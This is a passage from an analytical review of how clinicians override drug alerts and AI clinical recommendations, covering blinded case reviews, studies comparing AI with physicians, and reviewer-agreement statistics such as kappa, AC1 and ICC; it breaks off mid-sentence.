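Part of the 46% to 96% range in override rates, often quoted as evidence that clinicians ignore safety software, reflects what the researchers counted. Poly and colleagues take the 46% from Nanji's inpatient study, but Nanji and colleagues report that clinicians overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. The lower figure may include the other types of alert that Poly and colleagues list for the study. Override rates also vary by patient group. In the emergency department in Seoul, Yoo and colleagues found that physicians overrode 86% of alerts for patients with cuts and 49% for patients with nausea or vomiting.

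A high rate can also mean the alerts are bad. Park and colleagues judged the alert and the physician's response separately, using a scheme by McCoy and colleagues. An alert was relevant if it suited the patient's condition and helped the physician prescribe. The results for 382 alerts were as follows.

| | Appropriate response | Inappropriate response | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant alert | 13 (followed) | 15 (overridden) | 0 |
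| Irrelevant alert | 340 (overridden) | 8 (followed) | 6 |

Physicians overrode 355 of these alerts (92.9%), and 96% of those overrides were appropriate. However, only 28 of the alerts were relevant, and physicians overrode more than half of them (15).

Habit may explain this. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how repeated false alarms can make overriding automatic, so that clinicians also dismiss the rare alert that could prevent harm. If so, the effects of bad alerts and careless clinicians can't be fully separated, because bad alerts make clinicians careless. However, 28 relevant alerts is a small number, and the percentages don't describe the whole department because Park and colleagues deliberately chose alerts for 20 drugs that physicians often overrode.

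A low override rate does not mean that the overrides were appropriate. In the Boston intensive care units, clinicians overrode only 2.3% of the alerts about drugs that are risky for older patients, but the reviewers judged only 3 of the 21 overrides they examined appropriate.

### Harm after an override

Wong and colleagues also asked whether patients were harmed when a clinician gave the drug despite the alert. One person summarised the relevant parts of each record, and two reviewers who did not know whether the override had been rated appropriate decided whether the drug had injured the patient. This blinding is useful, but it differs from source blinding because it hides the earlier rating rather than who made the decision.

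Poly and colleagues report 16.5 harmful events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of harm were about six times as high after inappropriate overrides.

| Events per 100 overrides | After appropriate override | After inappropriate override |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 0.6 | 11.5 |
| Drug interaction | 2.0 | 11.4 |
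| Dose | 11.1 | 17.6 |
| Older patients | 0 | 11.1 |
| Kidney function | 0 | 30.8 |

The two headline rates equal the unweighted averages of these columns. They give the 21 overrides for older patients the same weight as the roughly 1,800 for drug interactions, so they aren't the rates for the whole sample. The conclusion still holds, because the interaction alerts alone show nearly the same ratio.

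The definition of harm is a bigger concern. The reviewers were sure that the drug was responsible for only 4 of the 56 events. The most common event was a lengthening of the QTc interval, which is the time the heart takes to recharge between beats, as measured on a heart tracing. A long interval raises the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm, but many patients never notice it. The researchers counted any interval above 500 milliseconds as an event, and they also used the interval before treatment to judge whether the override was appropriate. Patients who started close to the limit were therefore more likely both to have their override marked inappropriate and to cross the limit later, even if the drug made little difference.

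Other studies also found that harm was more common after inappropriate overrides, though they recorded few events. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarises the earlier study of intensive care at Brigham and Women's, which found 7 adverse drug events and a higher rate after inappropriate overrides. For a further study of alerts about maximum doses, most often for insulin, Poly and colleagues report 5.0 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones. Reviewers judged almost 90% of the overrides in that study appropriate, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of harm associated with high dose-range clinical decision support overrides*.

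The reviewers' verdicts therefore seem to help identify which overrides are dangerous. None of these studies can show that following the alert would have prevented the harm, because clinicians may make riskier overrides in patients who are already sicker.

### From alerts to AI advice

Much of the procedure also works for AI recommendations. Reviewers can read records independently and judge the advice separately from the clinician's response to it. Researchers can check whether the log counts overrides correctly and whether clinicians did the monitoring they promised.

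The criteria are harder to transfer to AI recommendations. A medication alert comes from an explicit rule, such as a maximum dose for patients with weak kidneys. A reviewer can look up the rule, check whether the software applied it correctly, and ask whether this patient is an exception. A machine-learning model that recommends sending a patient to hospital may not use any such rule. Researchers could write criteria for common situations, but for the rest, reviewers have to decide what they would have done. The broad grades in the Cedars-Sinai study, from optimal to potentially harmful, leave much more room for disagreement than a table of dose limits. Pharmacists reach a kappa of 0.9 with drug alerts, but it would be unwise to expect the same from these reviews.

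An alert appears after the physician has entered an order, so the computer has a record of what the physician decided before seeing the advice. Reviews of AI recommendations often lack such a record.

The response to an alert is also simpler, since clinicians usually either keep the order or change it. They can respond to a treatment recommendation in more ways. Singh and colleagues cite an experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues in which intensive care clinicians received AI recommendations for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some ignored the advice, some relied on it, and others weighed it against other evidence or adopted only parts of it. Partial adoption, such as Dr. Parker's short course of anticoagulants, fits neither "accepted" nor "overridden".

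Finally, reviewers of overridden alerts know that the clinician rejected the computer's warning, because cases are chosen for review on that basis. A pharmacist who dismisses the same useless warnings every day may sympathise with the clinician, and one who has seen a patient harmed may favour the alert. Blinding would be difficult because an alert warns against the clinician's order and makes little sense without it. Blinding is easier when an AI system proposes a full treatment plan, as in the invented case of the woman with chest pain.

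## Reviews of cases where AI and clinician differed

Reviewers in the Cedars-Sinai study of virtual urgent care rated the AI's recommendation better than the physician's decision in 20.8% of visits, worse in 11.3%, and equal in 67.9%. The national press covered the study in 2025 as another case of AI beating doctors. Four reviews from 2026 hid the source of each decision from the reviewers, and none found the AI better overall.

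### Where the AI's lead came from

Four physicians reviewed the Cedars-Sinai visits, spending about 20 minutes on each. If two reviewers scored a visit, each score counted for a half, and if three did, each counted for a third. The physicians read all 199 divergent visits but only 85 of the 262 concordant ones, so Zeltzer and colleagues counted each reviewed concordant visit 3.08 times to restore the clinic's real mix of cases. The percentages therefore describe all 461 visits, and most of the ties are visits where the physician and the software had made the same decision.

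If reviewers gave both sides the same grade in every concordant visit, as one would expect, then the AI did better in about 96 of the 199 divergent visits (48%), the physician did better in about 52 (26%), and the two tied in about 51.

In about 50 visits, over half of those where the AI's plan was rated higher, reviewers called the AI's plan optimal and the physician's inadequate, the third of the study's four grades. The study's examples of inadequate care include prescribing an antibiotic for a viral infection. Reviewers rated the physician's plan potentially harmful and the AI's optimal in only about 12 visits, and the reverse in about 3. In roughly 25 visits, both plans were inadequate or worse, and nearly all of these count as ties.

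Much of the AI's lead came from one kind of complaint.

| Symptoms | Visits (weighted) | AI better | Physician better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary | 89 | 40.8% | 9.2% |
| Respiratory | 299 | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| Vaginal | 33 | 14.4% | 14.4% |

Urinary symptoms account for about a fifth of the visits and about two thirds of the AI's net lead. Reviewers most often faulted physicians for leaving out a test or treating without one, for example by not ordering a urine culture for a patient with recurrent urinary infections. A physician on a video call may prefer to treat such a patient at once rather than send her to give a sample, and reviewers who follow the guidelines will always mark that down. For respiratory symptoms, the largest group by far, the difference was only 4 points and the confidence intervals overlapped.

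Reviewers also gave reasons for 111 divergent visits where the grades differed and at least one plan was inadequate or worse. They preferred the AI in 71 of these and the physician in 40. According to the study's abstract, the AI spotted "critical red flags", such as eye pain in someone who wears contact lenses, but the counts are small. Reviewers faulted physicians for missing a risk factor or red flag in 4.4% of the 111 visits (about five) and the AI in 3.1% (about three). The difference was clearer for in-person referrals. Physicians left out a necessary one in 15.2% of the visits, and the AI in 5.9%.

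Physicians were better at avoiding needless emergency department visits (8.0%), which the AI recommended for some young, healthy people with COVID-19. They adapted better when the patient's story changed between the questionnaire and the call (6.2%), such as when someone contradicted an earlier answer about shortness of breath. They also corrected diagnoses by looking at the patient (4.4%), as with a burst blood vessel on the white of the eye or thrush in the mouth.

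The last two groups make up about 12 of the physicians' 40 wins. In these visits the physician had information that didn't exist when the software made its recommendation. These cases are good evidence for keeping the physician's conversation with the patient, but they don't show that physicians reason better than the software when both have the same facts.

### How far to trust that lead

Zeltzer and colleagues did not hide which plan came from the software, because the AI and clinician plans were in different formats. They acknowledge that this may have biased the scores. K Health, which makes the software, paid for the study, and its employees helped extract the data, analyse it and adjudicate the cases. Researchers at Tel Aviv University and Cedars-Sinai designed the study and led the interpretation of the results.

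A fairly small bias could have produced the AI's entire lead of about 44 visits. The lead would disappear if reviewers had wrongly rated the AI higher in 22 visits where the physician did better (11% of the divergent visits), or in 44 that should have been ties (22%).

Reviewers also often disagreed with each other about the divergent visits. The first two reviewers' scores were more than one grade apart in 114 of the 199 divergent visits (57%), but in only 2 of the 85 concordant ones. When this happened, a third reviewer joined them, the three discussed the case, and each recorded a final score. They tried to agree but did not have to.

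The study's kappa of 0.756 comes from these final scores, so for the contested visits it measures agreement after discussion. The reviewers' agreement before discussion was almost certainly much lower.

In a critique in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, Shahriar, a physician, asks why experienced doctors differed so widely over such simple complaints. He notes that the study doesn't report what they disagreed about, how often they reached consensus, or whether the discussions helped the AI or the physicians. The last omission matters most because everyone in the discussion knew who had written each plan.

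Shahriar also points out that the study left out some visits. The software withheld its recommendations in 133 (21%) of the 639 visits with complete records. It does this when it estimates a mid-range chance that the patient needs an emergency department, and it then suggests only that the physician consider a referral. This is a sensible safety feature, but it removes from the study the visits where urgency is hardest to judge, even though physicians still had to make decisions in them.

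Zeltzer and colleagues consider their result a conservative estimate of how much the AI could improve care, because physicians may often have missed its advice. That would be true if physicians who read the advice took the good parts and rejected the bad. The study could not test this, and it had no follow-up data on the patients. The finding that physicians skipped tests recommended by guidelines is fairly believable, because anyone can look up the guidelines, but the AI's overall lead over physicians is much less certain.

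### A masked review in an eye clinic

In *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD*, Rothaus, Grün and colleagues (2026) hid both the AI's and the clinicians' decisions from reviewers, whose judgments favored the clinicians by a wide margin. The patients had neovascular age-related macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels leak under the retina and damage central vision. Injections into the eye control the disease, and at each check-up a specialist decides whether to inject or wait.

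At the study's clinic in Münster, Germany, retina specialists made this decision remotely in 429 examinations, using the current scan, earlier scans, the patient's eyesight and the case notes. A program called deepeye used only the current scan to score the same examinations from 0 to 100 for disease activity, and recommended an injection at 50 or above. The specialists decided independently of the program, so the divergent cases are not overrides.

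The specialist and the program differed in 72 examinations. In 39 the specialist chose to inject and the program would have waited, and in 33 it was the other way round. Three senior retina specialists graded all 72 again without knowing either decision. They judged each case first from the current scan, then with earlier scans added, and finally with the full record. They resolved their disagreements in a conference, and their judgment on the full record became the reference standard.

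The article's main text gives the outcome only for the full record. The reviewers overturned 12 of the 72 original decisions, siding with the specialist in 60 cases (83%) and with the program in 12 (17%). The study's table of results implies 11 overturned decisions, but this makes little difference to the result.

An obvious objection is that the reviewers, like the original specialists, had information that the program lacked. The study's analysis of causes allows a partial check. Using a cut-off just below 50, the program still disagreed with the final reference standard in 61 examinations. Subtracting the study's successive result tables from one another gives this breakdown:

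| Main reason for the disagreement | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Factors other than disease activity, such as a patient who refused treatment or had very poor vision | 14 |
| Poor image quality | 12 |
| Need for earlier scans or clinical history | 7 |
| Other, nearly all of them signs of disease that the program misjudged | 28 |

Missing information explains about a third of the disagreements (21 of 61). In the first group, the program may have been right that the disease was active, and the specialist right not to inject. But in 28 cases the program misjudged a usable scan that needed no further context, most often by underrating small pockets of fluid. Even reviewers who saw only the current scan would probably have sided with the specialists in many of these cases.

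Rothaus and colleagues also estimate how well the program would do on equal terms. They exclude the 19 examinations where the image was poor or the reviewers needed earlier scans or history, which raises the program's accuracy to 92.9%. This figure is too high because the team looked for such problems only when it adjudicated disagreements, so all 19 were examinations that the program had got wrong. Blurred scans that the program read correctly stayed in and counted as successes.

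The reviewers re-graded only 25 of the 357 cases where the program and the specialist agreed, and changed one. If those 25 were typical, the program and the specialist would have made the same mistake in about 14 examinations, though with only one error in the sample, the true number could be close to zero or several times higher. The study reports that the specialists' accuracy was 93.2%, but its own count of 13 changed decisions would give 97.0%.

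The difference between this result and the one from Cedars-Sinai can't be attributed to the blinding, because the two studies differ in too many other ways. The German clinicians were specialists making a routine yes-or-no decision, and their software worked from a single scan. The Cedars-Sinai physicians were generalists and emergency physicians choosing among many tests, drugs and referrals, where software that applies guidelines consistently has more chances to catch an omission.

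The reviewers in Münster also co-wrote the paper. One of them, Matthias Gutfleisch, had co-written a report on the program's development. If that made him favour the program, the masking left him little opportunity to act on it.

### Rating everything, including the agreements

Other blinded reviews have asked reviewers to rate recommendations from a whole caseload, not just from cases where AI and clinician differed. In *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, Streiffer, Press and colleagues (2026) did this at Penn Medicine, a health system in Philadelphia. They trained a model on the records of patients aged 65 and over to predict which diagnoses a clinician would record at a visit and which tests, scans and referrals they would order. They then fine-tuned a second version on visits with 25 clinicians whom colleagues had named as especially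 good diagnosticians.

Ten primary care clinicians each reviewed the charts of 80 visits. For each visit, the reviewer received one list of diagnoses and orders, which came at random from the general model, the fine-tuned model or the clinician who had seen the patient. Reviewers did not know the source. They marked every item they disagreed with and added any they thought were missing, and the researchers counted both as objections. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat two sources as equivalent if they differed by less than one objection per visit.

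| Median per visit | General model | Fine-tuned model | Actual clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections to diagnoses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Objections to orders | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Orders on the list | 6 | 8 | 4 |

The models passed the test for diagnoses, where reviewers raised on average about 0.3 more objections per visit to the models' lists than to the clinicians'. They failed it for orders, where reviewers raised 1.3 and 1.4 more. Longer lists give reviewers more to object to, but length doesn't fully explain the failure, because the models also failed when the researchers counted objections as a share of the list.

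The result for diagnoses is weaker than the word "equivalent" suggests. Reviewers typically had one objection per visit, so a model could receive nearly twice as many objections as the clinicians and still be judged equivalent. Many of the diagnoses were also long-standing conditions that the model could take from the patient's earlier records. Repeating a known diagnosis such as diabetes is useful, but it isn't where diagnostic errors happen. High blood pressure alone appeared in half of all visits, and the model's performance on less common diagnoses fell sharply when the researchers removed past diagnoses from its input.

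The study can't show who was right when the model and clinician differed, because no reviewer compared the two lists for the same visit. Each visit also had only one reviewer, so nobody can calculate how well the reviewers agreed. Its blinding is unusually clean, though, because a list of diagnoses and orders looks much the same whether the model or a clinician made it.

In the same study, the ten reviewing clinicians objected less to the treating clinician's actual orders than to the model's. The model had learned to order what clinicians usually order for similar patients, so when it differed from the treating clinician, it was in effect proposing the more conventional choice, which one might expect reviewers to prefer. They may have objected less to the treating clinician's orders because clinicians know why they want a test for a particular patient.

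Two studies of cancer treatment also blinded their reviewers, but each had only two reviewers. *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)* (Asoglu, Kose and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-5 with the tumour board at a university hospital in Adana, Turkey. The board is a weekly meeting where specialists from several fields agree on a treatment. For each of 242 women with gynaecological cancers, two oncologists scored both recommendations from 1 (completely inappropriate) to 5 (completely appropriate). The board's recommendations averaged about 4.7 and ChatGPT's about 4.5.

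Low scores matter more here than that small gap in the averages. The oncologists gave 5.0% of ChatGPT's recommendations a score of 1 or 2, compared with 1.4% of the board's. ChatGPT did worst with newer drugs, genetic testing and advanced disease, where a board is most likely to want help.

Asoglu and colleagues also gave ChatGPT each of the 242 cases three times on the same day. Its main recommendations were the same all three times in only 90 cases. A reviewer who assesses one answer is therefore assessing only a sample of what ChatGPT might have recommended, and a clinician who asks again may get a plan that nobody has reviewed.

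The blinding in Adana may have been imperfect. ChatGPT had to give its plan in a set structure with a rationale, alternatives and a follow-up schedule, and the article doesn't describe putting the board's decisions into the same format. The two oncologists had not attended the board's discussions of these patients, but they were co-authors from the same university and may have recognised the board's habits.

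Popescu, Jidveian-Popescu and colleagues (2026) took more care over format in *AI-Generated Treatment Recommendations in Newly Diagnosed Lung Cancer*. They asked four chatbots to recommend treatment for 27 patients at a hospital in Bucharest. A senior oncologist then wrote up each patient's real treatment under the same seven headings as the chatbots' plans. Two reviewers rated the five plans for each patient in random order, knowing that exactly one was real.

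The main reviewer gave the real treatments an average score of 4.52 out of 5 and the chatbots' plans averages between 4.37 and 4.48, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No plan scored below 3. Popescu and colleagues acknowledge that, with so few patients and nearly all the scores at the top of the scale, the study could have missed any difference that wasn't large. They also disclose that the main reviewer is married to the corresponding author. The second reviewer, who had no such tie, also found no significant difference. The only plan both reviewers flagged as potentially unsafe was a treatment that a patient had actually received.

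The chatbots' format had fields for acceptable alternatives and for information that might change the decision. Clinic notes rarely include either, so the oncologist filled in those fields afterwards to put the human decision in the same format. This meant the reviewers were partly rating text written after the patient was treated.

The reviewers also judged every plan by the standards of June 2026, although some patients had begun treatment up to two years earlier. The chatbots produced their recommendations that same June, some with access to the web. Any change in the guidelines after a patient's treatment began would have counted against the real treatment, even if that treatment was the best available at the time.

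### Divergent cases are not typical cases

A review of cases where AI and clinician differed also covers a particular kind of patient. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (Mahdavi, White and colleagues, 2026) shows this with 854 patients who had a stress echocardiogram (an ultrasound of the heart at rest and under strain) for suspected coronary artery disease. Both the cardiologists and a program called EchoGo Pro analysed the images.

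The study reports that the program and the cardiologist agreed in 512 cases, or 60%. Most of the other cases lacked a result from one of them. The program rejected 222 scans because of poor image quality, and the cardiologist reached no conclusion in another 7. Among the 625 patients with a result from both, they agreed on 82% and disagreed on the other 113.

Those 113 were more common among patients with other health problems.

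| | Diverged if present | Diverged if absent |
|---|---|---|
| Known coronary artery disease | 28% | 16% |
| Diabetes | 26% | 16% |
| High blood pressure | 22% | 14% |
| Any cardiovascular risk factor | 20% | 9% |

In 474 of the 512 cases where the cardiologist and the program agreed, neither found a problem. When the cardiologist did find signs of poor blood supply and the program had a usable scan, the program agreed in only 38 of 115 cases. The raw agreement rate across all 625 cases was 82%, but Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, is a much less impressive 0.30 or so.

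Some of this disagreement comes from how the study defines it. The program estimated whether an artery was at least 70% blocked, while the cardiologist looked for a part of the heart wall that moved abnormally under strain. A moderate narrowing could cause abnormal movement without reaching 70%, in which case both would be right. Mahdavi and colleagues did not adjudicate the 113 cases, so they can't say who was right more often.

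In a separate survey, 61 British cardiologists mostly blamed such disagreements on AI systems' inability to consider a patient's history and other illnesses. That fits the table, but so does the simpler explanation that patients with known heart disease have more abnormal scans, which are easier for two readers to disagree about than normal ones. The cardiologists also said they would respond to a disagreement by ordering further tests, looking at the data again or seeking a second opinion. A disagreement can therefore take extra time and money even if the clinician's first answer stands.

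The eye clinic had a similar pattern. Excluding the 17 examinations where the decision rested on something other than the scan, the program was wrong in about 25% of examinations with a middling activity score (33 to 64) and in 8% of the rest. Rothaus and colleagues suggest that the program should make no recommendation for scores in this range and leave those patients to a specialist, much as K Health's software already does with patients of uncertain urgency.

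If developers adopt such rules widely, reviews of divergent cases will measure something different. A program that gives no recommendation for borderline patients will produce fewer disagreements, and those that remain will be cases where its confidence was high. The share that reviewers decide in its favour could rise or fall even if it reads scans no better or worse than before. Two programs can be fairly compared on their divergent cases only if they gave recommendations for the same patients.

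Disagreements are concentrated in sicker patients, which also limits what a hospital can conclude from the reviewers' verdicts. If reviewers side with clinicians in 80% of divergent cases, that figure reflects clinicians' judgement in a group with more diabetes and heart disease than the clinic's patients as a whole. The hospital can't use it to predict how well the software would handle simple cases on its own.

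### Decisions about how much care a patient needs

Some algorithms recommend a level of care rather than a diagnosis or a drug. They may suggest whether a patient can go home from the emergency department, or whether someone with depression needs a self-help app, weekly therapy or a hospital bed. Clinicians override these recommendations too, and blinded reviewers could judge whether the level of care the clinician chose suited the patient's needs. A short literature search found no study that did this, in mental health or elsewhere, though one may exist.

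The nearest example in mental health is Chong, Hickie and colleagues (2023), *Digital Application of Clinical Staging to Support Stratification in Youth Mental Health*. They tested an algorithm that assigns young people to a clinical stage based on their answers to an online questionnaire before their first appointment at an Australian youth service. Those at stage 1a have mild, non-specific symptoms and may do well with self-guided or brief help. Those at stage 1b or above need a fuller assessment and usually more intensive care. Two psychiatrists who had helped develop the staging system jointly staged 131 of these young people from the same questionnaires, independently of the algorithm.

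The psychiatrists agreed with the algorithm in 119 cases (91%, kappa 0.67). However, they put 85% of the group in the higher category, so an algorithm that placed everyone there would have agreed with them in 85% of cases. For a service that wants to move people to lighter care, a more useful figure is that the psychiatrists thought 8 of the 24 people the algorithm assigned to stage 1a (a third) needed more care.

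These eight had milder depression and anxiety than others in the higher category, but considerably more trouble with work and daily life than the people whom both the psychiatrists and the algorithm placed at stage 1a. The psychiatrists may have given this trouble more weight than the algorithm did, in which case the disagreement would be about what counts as need. The study treats the psychiatrists' joint rating as correct by definition, so every disagreement counted as an error by the algorithm. The comparison included no treating clinicians' decisions, so there were no overrides to review.

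At least one study in emergency medicine includes real overrides. In the pilot study *Adrenomedullin for Risk Stratification of Emergency Patients With Nonspecific Complaints*, an algorithm suggested where each patient should go next, and the physician made the final decision. Physicians could overrule the suggestion for medical or social reasons, such as doubts about whether patients could look after themselves at home. They could also overrule it because of the patient's wishes or because the hospital had no way to move the patient on.

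Reviewers would have to treat these reasons differently. If a patient who needs a ward bed stays in the emergency department because the wards are full, the care is badly matched to the patient's needs, but the physician did nothing wrong. If a frail man goes home because he insists on it, whether the care matches his needs depends on whether "needs" includes what he wants. If reviewers were asked only whether the override was appropriate, their answers would not distinguish these cases from plain misjudgements.

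The form should also record whether any mismatch meant too little care or too much. Undertreatment can leave a suicidal teenager with only an app, and overtreatment can fill a scarce therapy place with someone who would have recovered without it. If a clinic's overrides err equally often in both directions, its average level of care will look right even though many of its patients are getting the wrong level.

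## How far reviewers agree with one another

Clinicians who decide how much care a patient needs can disagree even when they read the same file. Holman, Ruud and Grepperud (2012), in *Horizontal equity and mental health care*, gave 20 anonymous referral letters to experienced clinicians at community mental health centres in Norway. Each clinician decided whether to refuse each patient or treat them with low or high priority, and the clinicians at each centre then agreed on a joint answer as a team. One team refused 5% of the patients and another refused 50%. All 15 teams agreed on only five patients, who had severe conditions such as psychosis and were all given high priority. The teams split across all three options for another eight patients.

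Under Norwegian rules, clinicians should consider how ill the patient is, how much treatment would help and whether the benefit justifies the cost. These criteria can conflict. A patient with several disorders is more severely ill but may benefit less from treatment, and the guidelines let the clinician decide how to weigh the two.

A panel's finding that 70% of a hospital's overrides were appropriate means little if another panel of equally qualified clinicians would have said 40%.

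### Kappa, AC1 and lopsided verdicts

The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two reviewers give the same verdict. Its weakness is that two reviewers who approve almost everything will usually agree, even if they pay no attention to the files. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each gave as many "appropriate" verdicts as they actually did but assigned them to cases at random. If the first reviewer judges a share a₁ of the overrides appropriate and the second a share a₂, then p_e = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

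Gwet's AC1 has the same form but estimates chance agreement differently. For two possible verdicts, it uses p_e = 2a(1 − a), where a is the average of a₁ and a₂.

The two statistics can differ widely. Suppose two reviewers judge 100 overrides and agree on 88. Each is the stricter reviewer in six of the other 12.

| | Most overrides appropriate | Even mix |
|---|---|---|
| Both say appropriate | 85 | 44 |
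| Both say inappropriate | 3 | 44 |
| Reviewers disagree | 12 | 12 |
| Chance agreement according to kappa | 84% | 50% |
| Chance agreement according to AC1 | 16% | 50% |
| **Kappa** | **0.27** | **0.76** |
| **AC1** | **0.86** | **0.76** |

In the first column, each reviewer approves 91 overrides. Two people who approved 91 at random would agree on about 84, so reviewers who agree on 88 do only slightly better than chance. AC1 is based instead on the assumption that reviewers guess only on difficult cases, and that lopsided verdicts mean few cases were difficult.

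Kappa is low because the two reviewers mostly disagree about which overrides are inappropriate. Each flags nine, but only three of these are the same. AC1 is high because the reviewers would probably give the same verdict on an override picked at random. The low kappa is a concern for a hospital that wants to find its inappropriate overrides, but the high AC1 is somewhat reassuring if the hospital only wants to know whether most of its overrides are acceptable.

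Kappa and AC1 can each be misleading on their own. Two reviewers who approved 91% of overrides at random, without reading the cases, would have a kappa of about 0 but an AC1 of about 0.80. Conversely, kappa can be low for accurate reviewers when inappropriate overrides are rare. If two reviewers each judged 94% of appropriate overrides and 94% of inappropriate ones correctly, their kappa would be 0.77 if half of the overrides were inappropriate, but 0.39 if only 5% were.

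Studies should therefore report the counts behind these statistics so that readers can calculate agreement separately for each verdict. In the first column, the second reviewer agrees 93% of the time when one reviewer says "appropriate" and 33% of the time when one says "inappropriate".

In the emergency department study in Seoul, reviewers had a kappa of only 0.28 for whether physicians had responded appropriately to drug alerts. They judged over 90% of the responses appropriate, and that imbalance probably explains some of the low kappa.

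Barbaric, Benseler and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis*, report a high AC1 from even more lopsided ratings. Three rheumatologists rated an AI system's treatment advice for ten young patients with arthritis and agreed almost completely that it was safe, with an AC1 of 0.96. But only one of the 30 safety ratings was "unacceptable", so a version of kappa for three reviewers would be about zero. One such rating is too few to tell whether the rheumatologists would agree on which advice is dangerous.

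The same rheumatologists agreed much less about whether the advice was appropriate (AC1 0.46), and less than expected by chance about whether it was factually consistent (−0.19). They also wrote their own treatment plans. Two of the three pairs of rheumatologists each chose the same treatment for one patient in ten, and the third pair for none. Three specialists can thus all accept a plan as safe when each would have prescribed something else. Reviewers will agree far more when asked whether a plan is safe than when asked whether it is what they would do.

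### Grades, scores and verbal labels

Plain kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious. That makes sense for a yes-or-no verdict but not for a scale such as optimal, reasonable, inadequate and potentially harmful. Weighted kappa gives larger penalties to larger gaps:

κ_w = 1 − (total penalty observed ÷ total penalty expected by chance)

With linear weights, the penalty is 1 for a gap of one grade, 2 for two grades and 3 for three. With quadratic weights, the penalties are 1, 4 and 9. The choice affects the result, so researchers should make it before they see the ratings.

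For numerical scores, and often for grades too, researchers use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It measures how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between cases:

ICC = case variation ÷ (case variation + reviewer variation + residual variation)

Reviewer variation arises because some reviewers are stricter than others across all their cases. Residual variation is everything else, including a reviewer's lapses and unusual reactions to particular cases. Some versions of the ICC ignore differences in strictness and measure only whether reviewers rank the cases in the same order. Those versions would be wrong for an override study that reports what share of decisions passed, because a strict reviewer passes fewer.

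Holman and colleagues used a version of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) that includes differences in how strict reviewers are. For individual clinicians, the ICC was between 0.40 and 0.51, depending on whether the scale had three or five steps and how the analysis handled missing ratings.

Papers often describe such figures in words. Holman and colleagues quote a convention that calls 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They call their own results "fair (low)", although most fall in the "moderate" band. Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, use "good" where that convention uses "substantial".

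The labels also don't indicate which statistic was used. In the example of 100 mostly appropriate overrides, agreement is "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. Nor do the labels account for sample size. Barbaric and colleagues describe the AC1 of 0.46 as "moderate", but with ten patients a value that high could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20). A label also can't establish whether agreement is good enough, because that depends on the use. Reliability that is adequate for comparing two programs over hundreds of cases may be far too low for disciplining one physician over one override.

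### Would better care have prevented this death?

Researchers have studied chart review most closely for deaths in hospital. Reviewers read the record of a patient who died and judge whether better care would have saved the patient. Like reviewers of an override, they have to imagine what would have happened if someone had decided differently.

These judgements became controversial in the United States after the Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year. According to *How many deaths are due to medical error?*, the studies behind that estimate had not formally assessed how reliably reviewers judged what was preventable.

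In 2001, Hayward and Hofer analyzed 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven hospitals for US veterans. Reviewers rated almost a quarter of the deaths as at least possibly preventable and 6% as probably or definitely preventable, which was similar to earlier studies. But when one reviewer blamed an error for a death, most of the others who read the same record usually disagreed, according to California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors*. After adjusting for the variability of the ratings and for how long the patients would have lived anyway, Hayward and Hofer estimated that only 0.5% of the patients who died would have lived three months or more in good cognitive health if they had received optimal care. *Errors in the report on medical errors?* (2001) puts that at about one patient per 10,000 admissions.

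In *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016) reanalysed these reviews together with 653 reviews of 191 deaths in England and Wales, and split the variation in the five-point ratings into its sources.

| Source of variation | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between cases | 27% | 23% |
| Differences in reviewers' strictness | 14% | 17% |
| Residual | 58% | 60% |

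About three quarters of the variation was therefore unrelated to how preventable the death was. It persisted even though the British reviewers attended a day and a half of training and practised on sample records between sessions. The trainers aimed to prevent disagreements caused by misread forms or overlooked pages, not those caused by differences of opinion.

In both countries, about 9% of individual ratings put the death in the "probably" or "definitely" preventable categories. After Manaseki-Holland and colleagues removed statistical noise, fewer than 1% of deaths remained in those categories. Most of the high ratings seem to have come from individual reviewers judging a death more harshly than a typical reviewer would. The adjusted figure estimates what a typical reviewer would conclude, though, and that conclusion could be wrong.

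A reliability of about 0.25 is far below the kappas of 0.79 to 0.97 for overridden drug alerts, probably because the death reviewers had to form an overall judgement instead of applying written criteria. Reliability also depends on the question being asked. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* found good reliability for whether a patient had suffered an adverse event, but only fair reliability for whether it was preventable. The committee in that study found more adverse events when it reviewed the same records again, so reviewers can also be inconsistent with themselves.

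Reviewers of AI recommendations will probably agree more often on whether the physician ordered a urine culture than on whether it was acceptable not to order one for the patient.

### What reviewers' mistakes do to the total

Reviewers' mistakes generally don't cancel out, even in a large study. Suppose that reviewers judge overrides at two hospitals, and that they approve 80% of the overrides that really are appropriate (their sensitivity) and reject 70% of those that are not (their specificity).

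| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly appropriate | 70% | 30% |
| Appropriate and approved | 56% | 24% |
| Inappropriate but approved | 9% | 21% |
| Reported as appropriate | 65% | 45% |

The real difference of 40 points appears as only 20. Hospital A looks worse than it is, and hospital B looks much better than it is. With these error rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel out only at a hospital where exactly 60% of overrides are appropriate.

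If the error rates are known, a simple formula recovers the truth:

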